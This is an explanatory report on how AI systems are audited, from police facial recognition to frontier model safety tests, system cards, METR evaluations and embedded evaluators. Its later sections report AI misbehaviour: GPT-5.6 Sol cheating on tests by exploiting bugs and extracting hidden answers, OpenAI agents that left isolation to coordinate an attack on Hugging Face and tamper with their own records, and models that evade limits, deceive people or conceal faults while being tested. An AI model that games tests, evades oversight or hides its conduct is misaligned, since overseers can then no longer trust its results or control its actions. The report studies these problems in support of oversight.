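The inspectorate's findings in 2026 did little to support that confidence. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that investigators sometimes acted on a match without corroborating it. In a separate Home Office survey of people who use the database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Police were making more than 300,000 searches a year, but forces generally could not show that these improved their performance. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against such surveillance, objected that police were still using an algorithm they knew to be biased.

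The government now plans to legislate. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, police would have to show independent evidence that their software does not discriminate, and a new regulator could pause deployments. The article also says the government described the replacement algorithm as having tested "bias-free", which is a stronger claim than "no statistically significant bias".

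### What separates the systems that stopped?

| System | Who tested it | Was the result public? | Who could stop it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis software | Academics with no contract | Yes | The companies | Repairs, then pauses in police sales |
| Amazon's hiring tool | Amazon's staff | Only through the press | Amazon | Abandoned |
| Smart Check | City staff | Yes, after a records request | The city | Abandoned after a pilot |
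| Live facial recognition in London | Laboratory hired by the police | Yes | Police and ministers | In use at a stricter setting |
| Live facial recognition in Essex | Laboratory and university, for the police | Yes, after the pause | Essex Police | Paused |
| Police National Database search | Laboratory hired by the Home Office | Yes, after a long delay | Police and ministers | In use, replacement planned |

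No auditor in the table had the power to stop a system from being used. The owner or seller made the decision each time a system was withdrawn. The auditors' independence does not explain the different outcomes, since Amazon and Amsterdam tested their own systems and abandoned them, while the academics' audit led first to repairs. Publicity does not explain them either, because Amazon acted in private and the British government kept using the national database after a damaging report.

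The systems' performance fits the outcomes better. Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers, Amazon's tool recommended unqualified people, and the Essex cameras missed about half of those they should have recognised. The software used in London and for the national database did well on accuracy in the laboratory's tests. This is consistent with Raji and colleagues' view that it is easier to win an argument about whether a product works than one about values. But Smart Check and Amazon's tool were experiments, which are easier to give up than a database that police search every day. Six cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

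These cases show that audits sometimes contribute to a system's withdrawal and sometimes do not, but they cannot show how often either happens. Journalists and researchers tend to write about dramatic failures and public disputes, so the cases are unlikely to include companies that quietly drop a tool, or quietly keep one after a favorable report. It can also be hard to tell whether an audit contributed to a withdrawal. HireVue, for example, had begun to phase out facial analysis before its audit.

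Some systems also stay in use without any audit. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias. Neither needed a favorable audit to start using its model. Amsterdam may have needed one, because it built Smart Check after a scandal in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefit fraud. De Koning's team believed the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so the improved test result probably helped put the model into use.

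## What do safety tests before a frontier release measure, and by what standards?

Like the city of Amsterdam with Smart Check, the developer of a frontier model tests its own system and then decides whether to deploy it. Its staff examine what harm the model could help people do, how it behaves, and how easily someone can get around its safeguards. They compare some of the results with thresholds in the company's own safety framework, and the company publishes the findings in a system card. Outside evaluators often run some of the tests, but the developer draws the conclusions.

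### The tests behind a system card

Anthropic, an American developer, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The table gives examples of tests of the model, mostly from its *System Card* (2026).

| Kind of test | What the testers want to know | A result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Could the model help someone cause severe harm? | It ran simulated covert influence campaigns better than the earlier Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1 |
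| Refusal test | Does the model turn down harmful requests? | Working as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison |
| Red teaming | Can determined testers defeat the safeguards? | Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical-severity" way around them |
| Behavioural test | Does the model stay within its instructions? | It had the best score so far on Anthropic's main test |

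These tests examine different versions of the model. In the influence-campaign tests, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to help. In the refusal tests, it used the model without the extra safeguards that protect the public version, so customers may not get the answers that led to a poor score. Testing the protected version would reveal little about how the model behaves if someone removes those safeguards.

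Anthropic calls its main behavioural test an "automated behavioral audit". *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the company's most comprehensive test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. The test uses roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Because the test is Anthropic's own, it is a first-party audit at most.

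Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in another test, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that every attempt was low-severity and that the model reported them all itself. It also acknowledged that current evaluations cannot find every failure before a release.

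### One threshold, from test to conclusion

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its summary of the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic put Opus 5.5 through its set of chemical and biological evaluations.
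2. The results "differed only modestly" from those of Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier.
3. Anthropic had already judged that certain weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.
4. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of those weaknesses, which limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.
5. Opus 5.5 was therefore below CB-2 too.

Anthropic then released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stronger restrictions for general use.

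This judgement about a body of evidence rests largely on comparison with an earlier judgement. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too. Comparisons with the previous model can also hide a gradual rise. If each of ten models were 5% better than the one before, the last would be 63% better than the starting point. Anthropic's check on specific weaknesses gives some protection against this, provided that those weaknesses would stop someone from building a weapon.

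The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts a similar argument about Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, he accepts that a model about as capable as Mythos should fall on the same side of a threshold. But Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, and Anthropic still considered it weaker, partly because it wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. Mowshowitz replies that a skilled user would correct these habits and would not let the model sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour, $10,000 study. He also asks why Fable needed stricter biological safeguards if Opus 5 could do without them. Opus 5.5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5.1, so that question does not arise for it, but his doubt about what the weaknesses prove still applies.

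Anthropic relies even more on its own judgement to decide whether a model has reached the threshold for AI research. It writes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Mowshowitz complains that models score too high on the formal tests of autonomous work for the tests to distinguish between them, and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". He reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out that an earlier model had reached the threshold, and relied on a survey of its employees. He adds that every other developer's system is worse.

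Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company has good reason to revise a threshold when it learns more about a danger, but the factories in Gujarat could not change the legal limits on their pollution.

### What outside testers say their results mean

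METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR (2026) calls the evaluation preliminary and says it "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". METR also says its summary does not assess the model's alignment.

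Anthropic cites the work in two places. In the system card, it states its conclusion on AI research and then writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". In the launch announcement, it says that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model, and in the next sentence it reports the model's record score on the behavioural audit.

Neither statement is false. "Consistent with" is weaker than "confirmed by", and the card includes METR's summary. But a reader of only the announcement could easily conclude that METR had checked the model's alignment, and a reader of only the card's executive summary could think METR had checked the threshold.

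In a June 2026 post, METR (2026) wrote that it did not believe OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. But it warned against interpreting the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. In March, METR had instead reviewed Anthropic's written argument about the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, in what METR (2026) called an "external review".

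The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, takes a similar position. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under its earlier name, it said that its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to declare any system safe. Its results tend to describe what a model can do. For example, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once it had access to them.

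Outside testers mostly offer evidence, which developers use in certifying evaluations. This is reasonable if readers can see who drew which conclusion. It becomes audit-washing when a developer credits a tester with a conclusion that the tester declined to draw. Anthropic's wording for Opus 5.5 doesn't do this, but a hurried reader could still attribute such a conclusion to the tester.

### Three time horizons for one model

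METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much a result can depend on a scoring rule. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

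METR gave GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

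| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the tester drops those four attempts, the model has solved three out of six, or 50%, and its horizon is 16 hours.

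Each rule for counting cheating is open to reasonable objections. Counting it as failure can underestimate a model that might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data on several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why that interval runs to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate also extends the curve far beyond the longest tasks in the test, and METR does not consider its tasks reliable at that length.

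METR decided that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion about the model's ability on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Those may be good grounds, but the test designed to measure the ability did not settle the question. The difficulty extends beyond this model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

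The case resembles the hiring tool that passed one competent auditor's test and failed another's. The choice of scoring rule makes a much larger difference here, since the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. But METR published all three estimates and explained how it calculated them, so readers can see how much the choice matters. If METR had followed its usual rule and published only the first estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked roughly level with Opus 4.6, a model released months earlier.

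METR also treated the cheating as evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, and METR found it reassuring that such faults were obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed them. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. By the same reasoning, Opus 5.5's improved behaviour could mean that Anthropic has made a better-behaved model or one that hides its faults better, and the score alone doesn't show which. Reassuring results are also weaker evidence because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

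### Do safety scores measure safety?

A safety test can have a clear scoring rule and still measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined each of dozens of models' results on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly. A developer could therefore make a model more capable in general and present the resulting rise in its safety score as progress on safety.

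A test of truthfulness, for instance, may ask about common misconceptions. A model that knows more facts will do better on it, even if it is no more honest about what it knows.

This criticism applies to tests in a system card whose high scores count as good news, such as a behavioural audit. It doesn't apply to dangerous-capability evaluations, which are supposed to track ability and where a high score is bad news. Opus 5.5 is both Anthropic's best performer on the behavioural audit and, in the company's words, "the new leading model", so its results alone cannot separate good conduct from general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, a highly capable model that cheated unusually often, is evidence that a model can be capable without behaving well. Ren and colleagues' method would give a better answer if developers published behavioural scores for enough models.

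In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed cases of red teaming from industry and the research literature, and found that the term covered very different activities. Exercises differed in their purpose (often vague), the version of the system attacked, the testers and their resources, and what the company did with the results. The researchers think red teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

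Anthropic, for example, reported finding no critical-severity way around its safeguards. The meaning of that result depends on how skilled the testers were, how long they tried and what Anthropic counts as critical. A developer could report the same result after an afternoon of testing as after months.

### Are shared standards forming?

The standards argument applies to frontier testing because developers set different thresholds for similar dangers and decide for themselves how much evidence to publish. The different thresholds mean that "below CB-2" at Anthropic can't be compared directly with "below Critical" at OpenAI.

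Reviews of published evaluation reports have been critical. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant a model was not too dangerous. *Audit Cards*, whose expert interviews are discussed above, also reviewed existing evaluation reports. It found that most left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their access to the model.

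The cards also vary in length. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" beside Anthropic's, which he compared to doorstops. This is one commentator's view, and a long card can still lack the argument that Stein-Perlman was looking for, but a short card gives outsiders less to check. Although Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 relies on judgement, it reports results that an advertisement would leave out, including the model's low refusal rate for malicious requests.

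Defenders of these tests reply that the field is young and that common methods are appearing, and there is some evidence for this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, under which developers would explain details including how they drew out a model's abilities and how people performed on the same test. METR has applied its time-horizon method to models from several developers, and has developed a questionnaire about risk that OpenAI answered for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also opens its reports on that model and on Opus 5.5 with a note on its independence, and many of the hiring audits in New York would have benefited from a similar note.

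Better reporting would let an outsider see that a developer had tested a model for an afternoon, or had scored its cheating as failure. It would help less with setting thresholds for unacceptable danger. Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depends on how well a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and two careful evaluators with the same complete data could disagree about how much substitution is too much. Until developers agree on thresholds, or someone else sets them, an outside evaluator can check a company's measurements but must judge them by the company's own thresholds.

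## How independent are the outside testers of frontier models?

An evaluator that must use a developer's own thresholds can still report that a model has crossed one, as long as the developer cannot block the report. METR and some other well-known testers refuse payment from developers, so the objection that developers pay their testers does not apply to them. But developers still choose most of their testers, decide what the testers can examine and for how long, and often read the report before the public does.

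### Who pays for the tests?

METR gets its funding from foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. It says it has taken no money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the developers' models. The testers used about $400,000 of free credits over six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns an attack by OpenAI's agents. This is nearly four times what pymetrics paid for its audit. METR cannot pay salaries with credits, but without them it would have had to raise the money or analyse less data.

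The UK institute and its American counterpart are public bodies, so they do not need a developer's fees, but they still need access to its models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, OpenAI listed both institutes among the outside testers of its o3 model, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI said it had given its testers early versions of the model and the launch candidates.

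Government testers may also face political pressure. The American testing centre is part of President Trump's administration. He has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he will leave the companies to their own devices, according to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

Commercial contractors most resemble the auditors that hiring-software vendors paid. Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially. Accenture may meet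 that standard because it is large enough to survive losing one client. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, and Accenture appears to fail that stricter standard.

### What testers could see and publish

OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has let outsiders test early versions of its models with their own methods. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, thinks this kind of testing is too limited. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outsiders often received only the final version, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company is already using the model internally. These risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can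 learn by testing the model alone.

METR has begun to examine the companies as well as their models. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they monitored them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

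Such reviews can be harmless. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, listed what METR had removed from its public report on GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. He thought the company's review was reasonable because METR did not intend the report as "a robust formal oversight artifact". That defence would not apply to a report that a regulator or the public relied on as oversight.

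METR has also published criticism of a company that gave it access. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

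METR published two versions of this review. The first assessed the report METR had received, and the second anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR recommended reading the first, which left a public record of the original faults. If a company can correct its report before the review appears, readers may see only a good report and a favorable review.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

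This was closer to a harm-finding audit than most pre-release tests are, because everyone agreed that an attack had happened and the investigators only had to explain it. OpenAI was generous with some kinds of access. It first planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice when they said their data were incomplete, and gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR says the later visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly.

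The terms still left a lot out:

- **Dates.** OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.
- **Questions.** METR and OpenAI agreed on seven, including one that OpenAI had requested, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.
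- **Models.** The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had not released. OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others.

METR had asked for more in a proposal published on 28 July. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, how training had produced the behaviour was out of scope.

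The investigators also had to rely on OpenAI's technology to examine OpenAI's agents. There was too much material to read, so they searched it using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also powered agents in the experiments under investigation. METR found that the search had missed several cases of agents tampering with their own records.

In an unusually frank footnote to the report, METR says that it depends on good relationships with companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although it stands by its conclusions. No money had changed hands, but METR faced pressure similar to that on a paid auditor who hopes for repeat business. It also had a public-spirited reason to give in to that pressure, because future investigations could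 prevent harm.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model's training, talk to staff, and study how the company builds and uses its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

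Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. By 8 October Anthropic's position had reportedly softened.

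A week later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. Newer evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

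OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares some of the arrangements at the two companies. OpenAI's terms are taken from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
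|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, examining four agreed claims | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

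METR plans two assessments at OpenAI, one of which covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will instead report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it offers outsiders little independent scrutiny.

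### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's programme has so far fallen short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz also thinks the programme falls short of the pledge, but he welcomes it because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible.

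The publication rules could matter as much as the access. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one OpenAI used only internally. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full report, but it could not tell the public.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. If Apollo had no records to prove this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions.

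OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Employees may be reluctant to speak. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

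Apollo has also worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from deceiving people, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls. The earlier work gives Apollo useful knowledge, but it may also make Apollo less inclined to find fault with methods it helped to study. Some of the joint findings were unflattering, however, including one that models increasingly favoured whatever would please their graders over what users had asked for.

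### A verdict without the evidence

By the end of November, METR had published a report based on high-level access to Anthropic. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI was not due to start until early December. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

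That is a plausible reason, and it may even serve safety. But METR itself says that much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers who cannot see it have to trust that METR chose the right one.

METR's report at least includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of Google's redacted privacy assessment in 2012 had no comparable account from the assessor. Transluce has promised to publish its access requests, which ones OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A company that blocks a line of inquiry would then face some consequence.

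### Access instead of a fee

These arrangements are better than most vendor-paid bias audits in several ways. METR and Transluce take no payment for their work at the developers, and both publish the conditions under which they work. METR has also published an unfavorable review. But both work under contracts with the developers, so their embedded work is second-party by the definition used here, even though companies and journalists often call it third-party.

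A developer can pressure a tester by limiting access instead of withholding a fee. OpenAI, for example, must approve the Transluce employees who work inside the company and decides on every request for more access. The experiment in Gujarat does not show how strongly this pressure affects a report, because the auditors there needed the factories' money but had access either way. METR's footnote is direct evidence that limiting access can affect at least a report's wording.

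The programmes are also voluntary. A developer that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement and truthfully say that the pilot had ended. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, X could replace a critical auditor but could not go without one.

The small number of qualified testers adds to the problem. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, tested models from both before their release, and investigated OpenAI's worst known incident. One of its donors, the UK AI Security Institute, also tests frontier models. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that the organization competes with developers for staff because it needs people who understand current research. Testers can therefore be assessing former colleagues or future employers. OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help.

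The few outside testers may also overlook the same problems. METR's stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their models, and OpenAI's first group of embedded evaluators concentrates on alignment and safeguards. People with these concerns have little reason to make a model look safer than it is, so they may be less likely than a commercial contractor to give false reassurance. But they may pay less attention to other harms, and a developer could still cite their presence as evidence of broad scrutiny.

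More evaluators would help, but the companies have discussed a measure that could worsen the shortage. To protect trade secrets, they might bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express. If METR had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them would lose its most experienced outside evaluator, and METR could no longer compare the two.

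## Do safety tests make contested frontier releases look acceptable?

An evaluator with full access and editorial freedom could still help make an unacceptable release look acceptable. The legitimation argument, applied to frontier models, is that once a developer has tested a model, added safeguards and published a long system card, people will argue about the safeguards and forget to ask whether anyone should build or release the model.

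### What the tests leave out

Khlaaf and West (2025), both at the AI Now Institute, make a version of this argument about military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that because AI has no thresholds for how much risk a society is willing to bear, companies and AI safety organisations have pushed their own, citing an arms race and speculative existential risks. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones and so lower the standards for military AI. In the institute's summary, Khlaaf complains of "vague claims of capabilities".

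The engineers who tested the computer at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to support a claim that it would fail in no more than one in 1,000 emergencies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company's staff to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An outsider can check the engineers' claim against their tests, but two people could read the same OpenAI results and disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

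This criticism overlaps with the standards argument, because more rigorous tests would answer part of it. Khlaaf and West want general-purpose models to meet the same assurance requirements as other defence systems, which would mean more testing. But they also object that private groups are making life-or-death decisions about risk that belong to democratic politics, and no improvement in testing would answer that objection.

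Tests for catastrophic risk also leave out much of what AI ethicists study, such as the treatment of workers who label data, the use of people's work without consent, surveillance and discrimination. OpenAI's framework, for example, counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, including that existing tools could not already cause the harm and that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Police use of a model to search years of camera footage would probably fall outside these criteria, because it would erode many people's privacy gradually and older software could already do some of the work.

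OpenAI used the criteria to drop a risk it had tracked. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

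This narrowness is not audit-washing in itself, because OpenAI says its other safety work covers less severe harms. But when OpenAI announces that a model is fit for release under its framework, the announcement covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic still tests its models on influence campaigns, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies across the industry test for a narrow range of risks.

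### Do the tests presume that building should go on?

People who want developers to stop building more powerful models can object that a pre-release test assumes a release. OpenAI's procedure partly supports this objection. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards for a model and can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or recommend different terms or stronger safeguards. The listed options do not include recommending that the company abandon the model. The group also tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The harshest measure in the framework, a halt to development, lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

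OpenAI states the assumption openly in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The company does propose limits on how far AI should surpass people, though, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But it doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

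Critics can accept safety tests and still want developers to be ready to pause. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute praises Anthropic's "solid evaluations" of autonomous research and misalignment, and urges the company to restore its commitments to pause. The institute objects to what the company does with the results.

Evaluators can reply that their tests are designed to find danger. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have published policies under which they test whether models are approaching dangerous levels of capability. A high score is a warning that the company is supposed to act on. The public may also learn about the danger before a release. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, and announced this within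 a day. By contrast, several New York auditors had clients who paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it.

### Astra reaches the highest level

Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. The table shows how OpenAI's rules for such a model changed and what the company did when it had one.

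| Date | OpenAI's rule or action |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Will not develop a model further if its risk is still "critical" after safeguards |
| April 2025 | Will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses work on it that does not meet stricter security |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
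| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases Astra, with limits on cyber work |
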